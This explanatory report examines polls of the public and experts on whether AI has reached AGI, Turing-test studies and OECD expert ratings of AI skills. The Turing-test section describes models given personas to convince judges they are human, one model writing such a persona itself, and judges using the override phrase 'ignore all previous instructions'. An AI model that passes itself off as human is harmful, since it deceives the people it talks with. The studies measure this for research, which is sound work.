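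Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI as machines that think like people would make lawmakers overlook harmful systems already in use. Such definitions also complicate polls on AGI. An official who uses one already sets the bar for AI about where others set it for AGI, and may not see what "general" adds, while an engineer who counts number-plate readers as AI will see a very large difference between AI and AGI. The surveys took place before ChatGPT, and officials have since had plenty of contact with chatbots, so the gap between officials and engineers may have narrowed.

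### One question in three versions

The effect of a definition is easiest to see when the system stays the same, so here are three ways to ask about GPT-6 Astra. The second borrows from the Cybernews definition and the third from AI Impacts' definition of HLMI.

| Version | Question | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | "Is GPT-6 Astra an artificial general intelligence?" | Whatever the respondent already takes AGI to mean |
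| Broad | "Can GPT-6 Astra do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a trained person, including tasks it was not trained for?" | How many kinds of mental work it does well, and how it copes with new ones |
| Demanding | "Can GPT-6 Astra do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?" | Whether there is any task at which people are still better or cheaper |

Under the broad version, Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is important evidence that it is AGI, because the games were unfamiliar and came without instructions. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of long workflows, is evidence against but isn't decisive, since a system can do a wide range of tasks well and still be poor at some. Its lack of a body is irrelevant. A respondent who knows these results well could reasonably answer yes or no, depending on how wide a range of tasks they think the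 definition requires.

Under the demanding version, the same respondent can answer no simply because Astra cannot change a patient's dressing. The ARC-AGI-3 result doesn't affect that answer, and neither would a perfect score on AutomationBench. Price is also decisive only in this version, so a machine that did everything better than people but cost more would fail.

So a person whose beliefs about what Astra can do stay the same may answer yes to the broad version and no to the demanding one. If the first version then produced a figure between the other two, that figure would combine answers from people applying something like the broad standard, people applying something like the demanding one, and people thinking of robots or consciousness, so it would not be a neutral result.

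Another weakness of the demanding version is that everyone who understands it should answer no for any model that exists only on a computer. Yes answers would mostly come from people who had misread the question or skipped the definition, so they could be useful as a check on attention but would not measure opinion about AI. The broad version is the better choice for a poll because it leaves room for informed people to disagree, though respondents would still interpret "a wide range" and "a trained person" differently.

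A pollster could test all three versions at once in a split-ballot experiment. If 2,100 people were divided equally between the versions and about 20% of each group said yes, a difference of more than about 4 points between any two groups would be unlikely to be chance. The pollster could then ask everyone which tasks they think Astra can do, to check whether groups that answered differently about AGI held the same beliefs about the machine.

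## How much does the answer depend on who is asked?

In November and December 2024, 17% of one sample of American adults said that sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% of another. Both samples answered the same AIMS questionnaire in the same weeks, so neither the wording nor changes in the technology can explain the difference. Nobody appears to have run a similar comparison on AGI, but this one suggests how much a result can depend on where pollsters find their respondents.

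### Two samples of the same country

Pauketat and colleagues recruited 1,099 people through Ipsos and other commercial panels, the usual source for AIMS, and 1,510 through Prolific, a platform many academics use to recruit participants. They chose Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. The figures below are unweighted.

| | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
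|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI exists: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI exists: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AI exists: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible: yes | 35% | 41% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 47% | 6% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Works with AI | 19% | 31% |

With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely make the two "yes" shares differ by more than about 3 points. The Prolific respondents were also much more likely to give a definite answer. Among the people in each sample who did so, 27% of the first and 15% of the second said that sentient AI existed.

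More of the Prolific respondents thought sentient AI was possible, so they weren't simply more dismissive of machine minds. Of those who thought it possible, at most about half in the first sample and about a quarter in the second thought it already existed.

Even after weighting, the Ipsos and Prolific samples had statistically significant differences on 82% of the questionnaire's items. Chance would have produced such differences on about 5% if both samples had come from the same population. With 2,600 respondents, though, even a modest difference is statistically significant, so the 82% shows that the differences were widespread but not that they were large. For example, support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific sample.

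### Why the samples' make-up does not explain the gap

The obvious explanation is that Prolific attracts a different mix of people. Pauketat and colleagues tested this with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part explained by differences in their make-up and an unexplained part.

Suppose that people who have talked to a chatbot rate AI's mental abilities at 50 out of 100, and people who haven't rate them at 40. If 30% of one sample and 60% of another have talked to one, the samples should average 43 and 46. If the first does average 43 but the second averages 38, the second is 5 points lower when its make-up should have put it 3 points higher, so other factors must have lowered its ratings by 8 points. By this method, make-up would explain −60% of the gap (−3 ÷ 5) and other factors would explain 160% (8 ÷ 5).

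Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap between the Ipsos and Prolific samples came from differences in the samples' make-up. They did this for six indices of attitudes towards AI, but not for the question about whether sentient AI exists. On the index of how much mind people see in AI, the Ipsos sample averaged 45.6 and the Prolific sample 40.6. Make-up explained −44% of that gap, which means that based on make-up alone, the Prolific sample should have scored about 2 points higher than the Ipsos sample, not 5 points lower. One reason is that the Prolific sample had more exposure to AI, which in these data was associated with seeing more mind in it. Make-up also predicted a gap in the opposite direction from the actual one on three other indices, and it explained only 4% and 8% of the gap on the remaining two.

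Age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI evidently aren't the main reason these two groups answer differently. People who regularly take part in academic studies may read questions more closely or have seen questions about machine minds before. Commercial panels may include more people who click through carelessly, which would add some "yes" answers. Pauketat and colleagues did not measure these habits, and they suspect that unmeasured factors and interactions between factors account for much of the gap.

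### What this means for weighting

Weighting can correct a sample's make-up only on characteristics the pollster has measured. When Pauketat and colleagues weighted the answers to match the census, the gap between the samples on the mind index went from 4.99 points to 5.02, and the gaps on the other five indices stayed the same or grew slightly. They weighted the Prolific sample only by age, sex and ethnicity, so a fuller set of weights would have changed the results somewhat. But the decomposition suggests that making the samples alike in every measured respect would have widened the gap on four of the six indices.

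Weighting also makes a poll less precise. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,122 US adult citizens, the weights ran from 0.052 to 6.269, so one respondent's answer could count about 120 times as much as another's. The usual correction multiplies the margin of error by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of weights that average one. In this survey, s was 0.891, which raises the margin from 2.9 points to the 3.9 that YouGov reports.

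The Ipsos sample is probably the safer guide to the country because it matched the census better on education and income. It could still be unrepresentative in its views on machine minds, which the census doesn't record, and the members of both samples had signed up to take surveys. If two polls on AGI use different panels and their results differ by 5 or 6 points, the panels could account for the whole difference.

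### Age, education and use of AI

Few pollsters publish answers about existing AI by group. The most detailed breakdown is Morning Consult's, from April 2023, soon after GPT-4's release. The pollster asked whether existing tools were "capable of achieving" AGI, which some respondents probably took as a question about the tools' potential.

| Group | Capable of AGI: definitely | Capable of AGI: definitely or probably | Capable of sentience: definitely or probably |
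|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 26% | 72% | 53% |
| Aged 65 or over | 13% | 70% | 28% |
| No bachelor's degree | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| Postgraduate degree | 29% | 78% | 55% |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 16% | 66% | 35% |
| Used AI at least weekly | 39% | 83% | 68% |

Young adults were twice as likely as the oldest adults to be definite about AGI, but almost the same share of each group said yes overall. On sentience, the two groups were 25 points apart. A sample with too many young people would therefore have overstated belief in sentient AI but barely changed the total share saying yes on AGI.

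People with postgraduate degrees were more likely to say that current AI systems are AGI, and they also used AI more. About 60% of them had used it in the past month, compared with 27% of people without a bachelor's degree. Across the whole sample, 80% of those who had used it said yes, compared with 66% of those who hadn't. Multiplying the 33-point difference in use by the 14-point difference in belief, as in the Oaxaca-Blinder method, suggests that AI use accounts for about 5 points of the gap between the education groups, or less than half.

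Greater knowledge might explain some of the rest, but pollsters usually measure knowledge by asking people to rate their own. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, college graduates and people with high incomes were more likely to report a working knowledge of AI, but their answers may reflect confidence as much as understanding.

The age pattern was different in YouGov's survey, which ran from 8 to 11 August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. 41% of people aged 65 or over said that AI was already better than professionals at creating software, compared with 18% of those under 30. The figures were 34% and 18% for scientific research, and 55% and 29% for translation. These gaps are larger than the 10 points or so that chance could easily produce between groups of this size. Among those under 30, 26% said that AI was much worse than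 professionals at creating software, compared with 9% of the oldest group, so the difference was not just due to young people being undecided.

Use of AI can't explain this, since 41% of the oldest group never used it, about twice the share in the youngest. Dislike of AI is at best a partial explanation. Pew Research Center's chart *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (February 2026) shows that young adults were more sceptical and older adults less sure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. But in YouGov's 2025 survey, the youngest group was no more negative about AI's effects on society than the oldest (44% and 48%). Perhaps younger adults had seen more of AI's mistakes in their studies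 and jobs, while older people relied on news reports about its successes.

Differences between political parties have not been stable either. In Morning Consult's 2023 poll, 74% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said existing tools could achieve AGI. When YouGov asked in July 2026 whether AI was better at thinking than various public figures, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say yes for most of the figures. In both polls, supporters of the party that used AI more also rated it more highly.

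### Does using AI raise people's opinion of it?

The same YouGov survey found that frequent AI users were more likely than people who rarely or never used it to rate AI above humans on factual knowledge, complex reasoning and creativity. As with Colombatto and Fleming's finding about consciousness, using AI may change people's opinions of it, or their opinions may affect how much they use it. Some of the link may also come from how people answer surveys, since a respondent who tends to pick the most positive option will report using AI often and also say that it can do everything they are asked about.

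The AIMS comparison gives reason for caution about this link. Within its samples, people with more exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it. But people in the Prolific sample, who had far more experience of AI than those in the other sample, saw less mind in it on average and were less likely to say that sentient AI existed. These results suggest opposite effects of experience, and neither shows how starting to use AI would affect a person's opinions.

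Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help researchers see whether a change in use came before a change of opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July 2026. Between the two surveys, the gap between heavy users and non-users in the share expecting AI's impact to be positive grew from 12 to 20 percentage points, while the share of all respondents who were positive barely changed, from 17% to 18%. This could happen if lukewarm users stopped using AI and enthusiasts continued, but chance could also explain much of the change. The questions were about AI's impact and regulation, not what AI can do now.

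An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could offer a free subscription to a random half of a group of non-users, then ask everyone a few months later whether AI had reached human level.

### Experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 2024, when GPT-4o was among the leading models. From 12 to 18 August, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random rather than relying on volunteers. From 14 August to 31 October, it surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found among speakers and authors at 21 AI conferences.

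| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |

Most of these gaps concern whether AI will be good for people, not how capable it is. People can dread or welcome AI whether or not they think AGI has arrived. The report presents no result on whether AGI already exists. It covers whether AI will be able to think on its own only as one of its predictions for the next 20 years.

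The questions about occupations come a little closer to measuring views of AI's capability. Experts were much more likely than the public to foresee job losses for truck drivers but less likely to foresee them for musicians, teachers and doctors, so they didn't expect more from AI across the board. These answers are also forecasts, which depend on demand and regulation as well as on what machines can do. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues is a better model for a comparison on AGI because it asked researchers and the public the same question about existing AI, though that question was about subjective experience.

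Pew's results also depend on which experts replied. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so Pew's experts are a broader group than the machine-learning authors in AI Impacts' surveys. In that group, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive impact. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the respondents must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. Pew did not weight the experts' answers because no reliable figures exist for the make-up of the profession, and it treats the results as the views of those who replied.

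### Respondents with a stake in the answer

In Pew's expert survey, McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Loyalty or self-interest could partly explain the gap, but company staff may also know more about their employers' safeguards, and researchers who distrust companies may choose to stay at universities. The question was about companies' conduct, so the answers don't show that company staff overrate what AI can do.

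A financial interest does not necessarily push everyone towards saying that AGI exists, because claiming it may attract regulators as well as investors and customers. Leaders of the same company can also differ. Greg Brockman of OpenAI welcomed the AGI era days after Sam Altman, who also leads the company, had reportedly dismissed the term.

Academic critics can also have something to lose. A researcher who has argued for years that language models cannot reason has a reputation to protect, and one who works on a rival approach may be competing for the same grants. Gary Marcus has long been such a critic, but whether he was right to expect Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks depends on how Astra performs on them.

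In a survey, the effect of such interests also depends on how many respondents share them. Of the 303 people in Højer and colleagues' survey, 59 worked in industry. If their jobs made them 20 percentage points more likely to call current systems intelligent, removing that effect would lower the overall share from 29% to about 25%, and a clear majority would still say no. Respondents to an anonymous questionnaire also have less reason to promote a product than a chief executive speaking in public.

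Pollsters could ask respondents to an AGI survey who employs them and whether they own shares in an AI company, then compare people of similar seniority in the same field. Any remaining gap would not prove bias, because laboratory staff often use models before their release. When asked about "current AI", they may be judging a more capable system than university researchers have been able to try.

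## What do Turing tests show about ordinary people's judgement of AI?

In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and must decide whether the other party is a human or a machine. In an experiment first reported in 2025, judges chatted online with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 73% of the time they picked GPT-4.5 as the human. A judge's answer can be marked right or wrong, which is hard to do with a survey respondent's opinion about whether AI has reached human level.

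### Turing's game and its two modern forms

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. As *Who are you?* (2026) explains, he began with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be her. In the version most researchers now use, a human and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. Turing argued that if people could not tell the two apart, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

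Turing also predicted that in about 50 years' time an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast rather than a pass mark. It would be a low pass mark, since a machine would need to fool only 30% of judges. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) recall in *Human or Not?* that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges at a 2014 competition that it was human. Critics argued that judges will forgive a child writing in a foreign language for bad grammar and gaps in knowledge.

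Modern Turing tests take two forms. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and must decide which is the human. A judge who can't tell them apart will pick the machine as the human about 50% of the time by chance.

In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single partner and says whether it is human. A 50% rate of "human" verdicts has no special meaning here, because the rate depends partly on how trusting the judge is. A judge who can't tell humans from machines but calls 70% of all partners human will give the machine a rate of 70%, while a more suspicious judge who also can't tell them apart might give it 30%. The machine's rate is informative only when compared with the rate for humans.

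In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran a two-party test with five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, real humans 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. The 13-point gap between real humans and GPT-4 suggests that judges could tell them apart a little, despite the paper's title and a GPT-4 figure close to 50%. If half of their partners had been human and half GPT-4, judges would have correctly identified 67% of the humans and 46% of the GPT-4 partners, or about 57% overall. A second group of judges, all undergraduates, took the newer GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time and real humans 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

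### A game with 1.5 million players

The largest Turing-style test so far was an online game called "Human or Not?", which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in 2023. More than 1.5 million people played it in the first month. Each chat lasted two minutes, with at most 100 characters per message and 20 seconds to write it, so each side usually sent only four or five messages. The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4, and AI21 gave each bot a character, such as a witty factory worker from Rio de Janeiro who makes spelling mistakes and is bad at maths.

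Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right in 73% of games with a human partner and 60% of games with a bot. They took 73% of the humans but only 40% of the bots for human, a gap of 33 points, so they could evidently tell many of the bots of 2023 from people after only two minutes. Jannai and colleagues call the 60% "not much higher than chance", but 50% is the wrong comparison in a two-party test, where the bots' 40% should be compared with the humans' 73%.

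The gap might have been wider if many people hadn't pretended to be bots for fun. "As an AI language model" became one of the most common phrases in messages written by humans. The percentages are precise because the game was so large, but its players are representative only of English speakers who enjoy such games.

### Choosing between a human and a machine

The 73% for GPT-4.5 comes from a three-party test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge was trying to identify. Judges saw the two conversations side by side and had up to five minutes. The typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, and the researchers analysed 1,023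 games.

The researchers gave the language models one of two instructions. The basic one told the model to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human, and included background information such as recent news. The "persona" instruction also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had chosen this persona and the two main models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, after testing five instructions and seven models. The results therefore show what well-directed models can do rather than how a chatbot normally comes across.

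The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | Instruction | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

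The persona instruction doubled GPT-4.5's rate, from 36% to 73%, and raised LLaMa's by 18 points. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges. GPT-4o did not receive the persona instruction in this study, so its 21% should be compared with GPT-4.5's 36%, not with the 73%. In the earlier two-party test, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time.

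Jones and Bergen argue that a model which needs instructions can still pass, because every AI system needs some kind of programming, and a model without any would admit to being an AI. That seems right, but the basic instruction told the models the goal, and they still couldn't work out how to reach it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so.

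### What a rate above 50% means

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its rate was not significantly below 50%. This rule makes passing easier in a small study. Among Prolific judges, GPT-4.5 with the basic instruction had a rate of 42%, which did not differ significantly from 50% because there were only 76 games. With four times as many games, the same rate would have been a clear failure. The results for ELIZA are a partial safeguard, since they show that the judges paid enough attention to spot a weak machine.

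The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't depend on this rule, because its rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. Its judges were right only 27% of the time, so they would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict. GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from the humans in one sense, since judges noticed a difference in its messages but took it as a sign of humanity.

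A machine can be judged human more often than a real person because judges can't detect a human directly. They compare each party with their own idea of how people and AI write, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen accept that one could call this a failure of imitation, but they point out that people also vary in how human they seem, so some real people would be judged human more often than most others. The comparison was also a little uneven, because GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and the human participants were not. They might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been given the same instruction.

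### Longer, foreign-language and spoken tests

Five minutes gives judges little time to identify a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and the time fixed at 15 minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before, but still picked GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA 17% of the time.

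The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% with Prolific judges to GPT-5's 59% could be due to the extra time or to the change of model. The comparison is fairer for LLaMa, because the model, persona and source of judges stayed the same. Its rate fell from 65% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer conversations may help judges somewhat, but even with ten extra minutes they identified the human less than half the time.

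Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it is trained on far less Finnish text than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. In May 2026 they had 36 people question a human and ChatGPT 5.2 in a three-party test. Of these judges, 17 correctly told the human from the model, 16 were wrong, and 3 were too uncertain to count either way.

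Segersven and Henttonen measured success by subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones and dividing by the total, so that 1 means every judge was right and 0 means chance. The score was (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. With so few games the margin of error is about 0.33, so the true figure could be as high as 0.36, at which judges would be right more than twice as often as wrong. The result is therefore no evidence that Finns could spot the model, but they could still have had a useful degree of skill. Judges also asked only about five questions each, so the questioning was less thorough than the length of the games (30 to 100 minutes) might suggest.

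The Finnish test is more informative about instructions. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT and asked it to suggest an instruction that would make a model answer credibly, instead of writing a persona themselves. It produced one much like Jones and Bergen's, for a young Finn who writes short, casual messages, sometimes hesitates or forgets things, and avoids lists and balanced arguments. The researchers added only a requirement that each answer match the length of the human's. So by 2026 at least one model could work out for itself what it takes to seem human, which Bergen had doubted earlier models could do, though it did so in a separate step and at the researchers' request.

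Machines have done much worse in speech. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English or Chinese. By September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgements after listening to the recordings, most of which lasted 20 to 60 seconds. They judged the voice systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems scored close to humans on logical coherence and on remembering what the speaker had said, but their flat rhythm, weak emotional expression and lack of breaths and "ums" revealed that they were machines. The failure is more striking because the judges could not ask questions, but the recordings are at least a year old and voice systems may have improved.

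Other variations have had mixed results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions in which they all judged whether the others were human, and participants still sometimes mistook the models for people. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test on rock climbing, in which a model got the facts and the slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

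Climbers are experts in climbing rather than AI. Jones and Bergen say future studies should recruit specialists in AI or psychology as judges, to find out whether anyone can reliably spot a machine. No large test published so far appears to have done this or to have included GPT-6 Astra. The newest model in these studies is ChatGPT 5.2.

### What judges look for

Modern judges mostly make small talk, whereas Turing imagined interrogators asking about poetry, chess and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen sorted their five-minute games by what the judges did, and a game could fall into more than one category.

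| What the judge did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Made small talk about daily life or personal details | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asked directly whether the other party was human | 19% |
| Tested awareness of the surroundings, such as the weather or the game's layout | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning | 12% |

Linguistic style, such as typos or slang, made up 27% of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, and the flow of the conversation another 23%. Many judges reported only a gut feeling. Knowledge and reasoning came up much less often.

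In the Finnish test, judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right. They took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times and were right only twice. In earlier studies where one group of people tried to pass as members of another, language had been the most reliable way to identify the impostor. The Finnish judges seem to have used a rule that works on people and assumed that a chatbot can write only formal Finnish.

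Players of "Human or Not?" made the same mistake three years earlier. They identified bots 60% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time when they commented on spelling. They identified rude bots only 52% of the time, apparently because they thought of AI as polite. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges likewise chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

Judges in Jones and Bergen's study were most accurate when they tested for a machine's known weaknesses, either by typing nonsense or by trying a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override a model's orders. These tactics were rare, and the judges who used them may have been more skilful in other ways too. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches, probably because language models are trained on many descriptions of things like being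 in love.

Jones and Bergen found that chatbot use, knowledge of language models and age had no consistent effect on how well people judged. For speech, Li and colleagues found that familiarity with AI did matter, as the most familiar listeners were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. An experienced listener may learn to recognise an artificial voice, whereas using an ordinary text chatbot teaches people its default writing style, which a persona changes.

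Many judges evidently think of AI as formal, courteous and free of spelling mistakes, and survey respondents who are asked whether AI has reached human level may well have the same picture in mind. That picture reflects how companies make their chatbots behave more than what the underlying models can do, so even someone who uses the models every day could underrate them.

### Is seeming human evidence of general intelligence?

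There is a reasonable case that passing a Turing test is evidence of general intelligence. Most AI benchmarks consist of fixed questions, and a model can do well on them because it saw similar ones in training. A judge in a Turing test can raise any subject, follow up a weak answer and change tactics, and over a thousand games, hundreds of people separately try to find something the machine can't do. Segersven and Henttonen argue that critics who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate what the machine has done, because fluent conversation within a community normally requires knowledge that people acquire only by taking part in it. Americans surveyed in 2023 also chose holding a conversation more often than any other test of human-level AI.

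Although judges in a Turing test can ask about anything, the test measures only the abilities that their questions happen to cover. Eight messages of small talk don't require an AI to complete a long project or learn a new skill, and they usually don't include a hard problem. GPT-4.5 could have been very bad at all of these and still won most of its games. Specialists' definitions of AGI focus on such abilities, which may be one reason most researchers in Højer and colleagues' survey thought no existing test of intelligence was adequate.

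The effect of the persona is stronger evidence against treating the rate as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability whether judges picked it as the human 36% or 73% of the time. Only its instructions about what manner to adopt had changed. The researchers chose that manner, so the higher rate doesn't show that GPT-4.5 could have chosen it, even if one counts such a choice as a kind of social intelligence.

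Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks alone cannot explain the result, because a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than a real person in at least half of its games. ELIZA's win rate of 17–23% supports them, since it relies on little besides such tricks. But when both parties answer sensibly and the judge can find nothing wrong with either, a trick such as a bit of slang could still decide the game. GPT-4.5 probably got close to 50% through competent conversation, and its persona's style could account for much of the rest. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence is only part of that.

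Judges also faced a different question from poll respondents: they had to decide who was typing, not whether AI matches people across most cognitive tasks. A judge who learns that the "student" they chatted with was GPT-4.5 might decide that AI is more capable, or five minutes of chat easier to fake, than they had thought. Jones and Bergen asked participants how intelligent they considered AI to be, and found no consistent link between the answers and the ability to recognise AI. The answers were related to accuracy among the Prolific judges but not among the undergraduates.

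A machine can also fail the test by being too capable. One of the most reliable reasons Jones and Bergen's judges gave for their verdicts was that one party didn't know something any AI should know, and so had to be the human. To avoid this problem, AI21 told some of its bots to be bad at maths, and the instruction ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish test warned against understanding everything too quickly. A system that answered every question correctly and at once would lose nearly every game, so a low rate of being judged human is even weaker evidence against AGI than a high rate is for it.

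## How accurate are experts when they rate what AI can do?

In 2016 Vasile Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, judged that AI could answer 70% of the numeracy questions in a test for adults, leaving aside those he was unsure about. Five years later he judged that it could answer only 2%, because this time he was imagining a more general system, which he thought was still out of reach.

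An expert's rating of what AI can do should be easier to check than an opinion about AGI, because a system either solves a problem or doesn't. But we can only check a rating if we know which system the expert was rating, and in the most detailed study of this kind, the experts were often rating different ones.

### Fifteen computer scientists and a test for adults

Rus took part in two studies by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes the second, which used questions from PIAAC, an OECD survey that tests the skills of people aged 16 to 65. The literacy questions require people to find and interpret information in everyday texts such as job adverts and web pages. The numeracy questions involve things like budgets, charts and measurements.

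In late 2021, 11 computer scientists used an online survey to rate how confident they were that AI could answer each of the 113 questions. They could choose 0% ("No, AI cannot do it"), 25%, 50% ("Maybe"), 75%, 100% or "don't know". Ten days later, after seeing their own ratings next to the group's averages, they met online for four hours to discuss the questions they had disagreed on most. They could then change their ratings. They disagreed so much about the numeracy questions that the OECD recruited four specialists in AI mathematical reasoning, who rated those questions in September 2022 with fuller instructions.

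To turn the ratings into a score, the OECD counted 75% and 100% as yes, counted 0% and 25% as no, and ignored the rest. If more than half of the remaining ratings for a question were yes, the OECD counted the question as one AI could answer.

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions AI could answer, by majority vote | 80% | 66% |
| Expected score of an average adult | 50% | 57% |
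| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |
| Questions on which at least two-thirds agreed | 48 | 18 |
| Ratings of "maybe" or "don't know" | 20% | 12% |

By this measure, AI was well ahead of the average adult in literacy and somewhat ahead in numeracy. The experts also thought that different numeracy questions are hard for AI than for people. They expected AI to answer only 67% of the questions easiest for people, fewer than a person of modest ability would. A question about counting bottles in a picture received the lowest rating because packaging hid parts of many bottles, so a wrong answer would reflect trouble recognising objects rather than trouble counting.

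The numeracy score of 66% is much less reliable than it looks, because a majority vote can turn a near tie into a clear result. Suppose eight of 15 experts say yes to every question and the other seven always say no. The OECD's rule gives AI a score of 100%, but if one of the eight switches to no, the score drops to 0%. Averaging the votes would give 53% and then 47%, which is more stable but also misleading, since nobody on the panel thinks AI can answer about half of the questions.

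The real panel was close to this. Five of the 15 experts rated AI at 20% or lower on numeracy overall, and four rated it at 80% or higher.

### Which machine were they rating?

One of the disputed questions shows a saleswoman's travel log and asks how much her employer owes her for the last trip, which takes one multiplication and one addition to work out. Some experts said developers could solve it by training an existing question-answering system on enough similar tables. Others accepted that this might work for a single question but doubted that one system could solve this question and all the others, so they gave a lower rating. The OECD had asked for ratings of a single system that could take the whole numeracy test, but many experts normally worked on systems built for one narrow task and rated each question separately.

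None of the original 11 experts changed any ratings after the discussion, but it helped the OECD understand why they disagreed. Both sides seemed to accept that a set of narrow solutions could pass the test and that nobody had yet built a machine with general mathematical ability.

The four specialists had clearer instructions about how general the system should be, but their ratings also ranged from very low to mostly positive. This time the disagreement came from another instruction, which told experts to allow for a year of work and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. All four agreed that AI could not yet pass the test but soon would. Three therefore reasoned that a year's work would probably succeed, and gave middling to high ratings. The fourth rated the techniques as they stood and gave low ratings.

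These problems also distorted the comparison over time. The panel's numeracy score fell by 14 percentage points between 2016 and 2021, a result the OECD calls implausible. But when the OECD counted only the votes of the six experts who had served on both panels, the score rose at every level of difficulty, including from 54% to 93% on questions of upper-middling difficulty. Whether AI appeared to have improved or declined thus depended on who was on the panel. In literacy, the score rose with either group, from 55% to 80% for the full panel and from 48% to 85% for the six repeat members.

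### Checking the ratings against real models

Nobody built the system the experts imagined, so its score is unknown. ChatGPT came out about a year after the first round of ratings, and the OECD presents it as an example of what language models can do with text. It ran on an upgraded version of GPT-3, the model many of the experts had in mind. But ChatGPT's score on PIAAC would not have shown whether the optimists were right about 2021, because OpenAI had improved the model since then and had not spent a year preparing it for the test.

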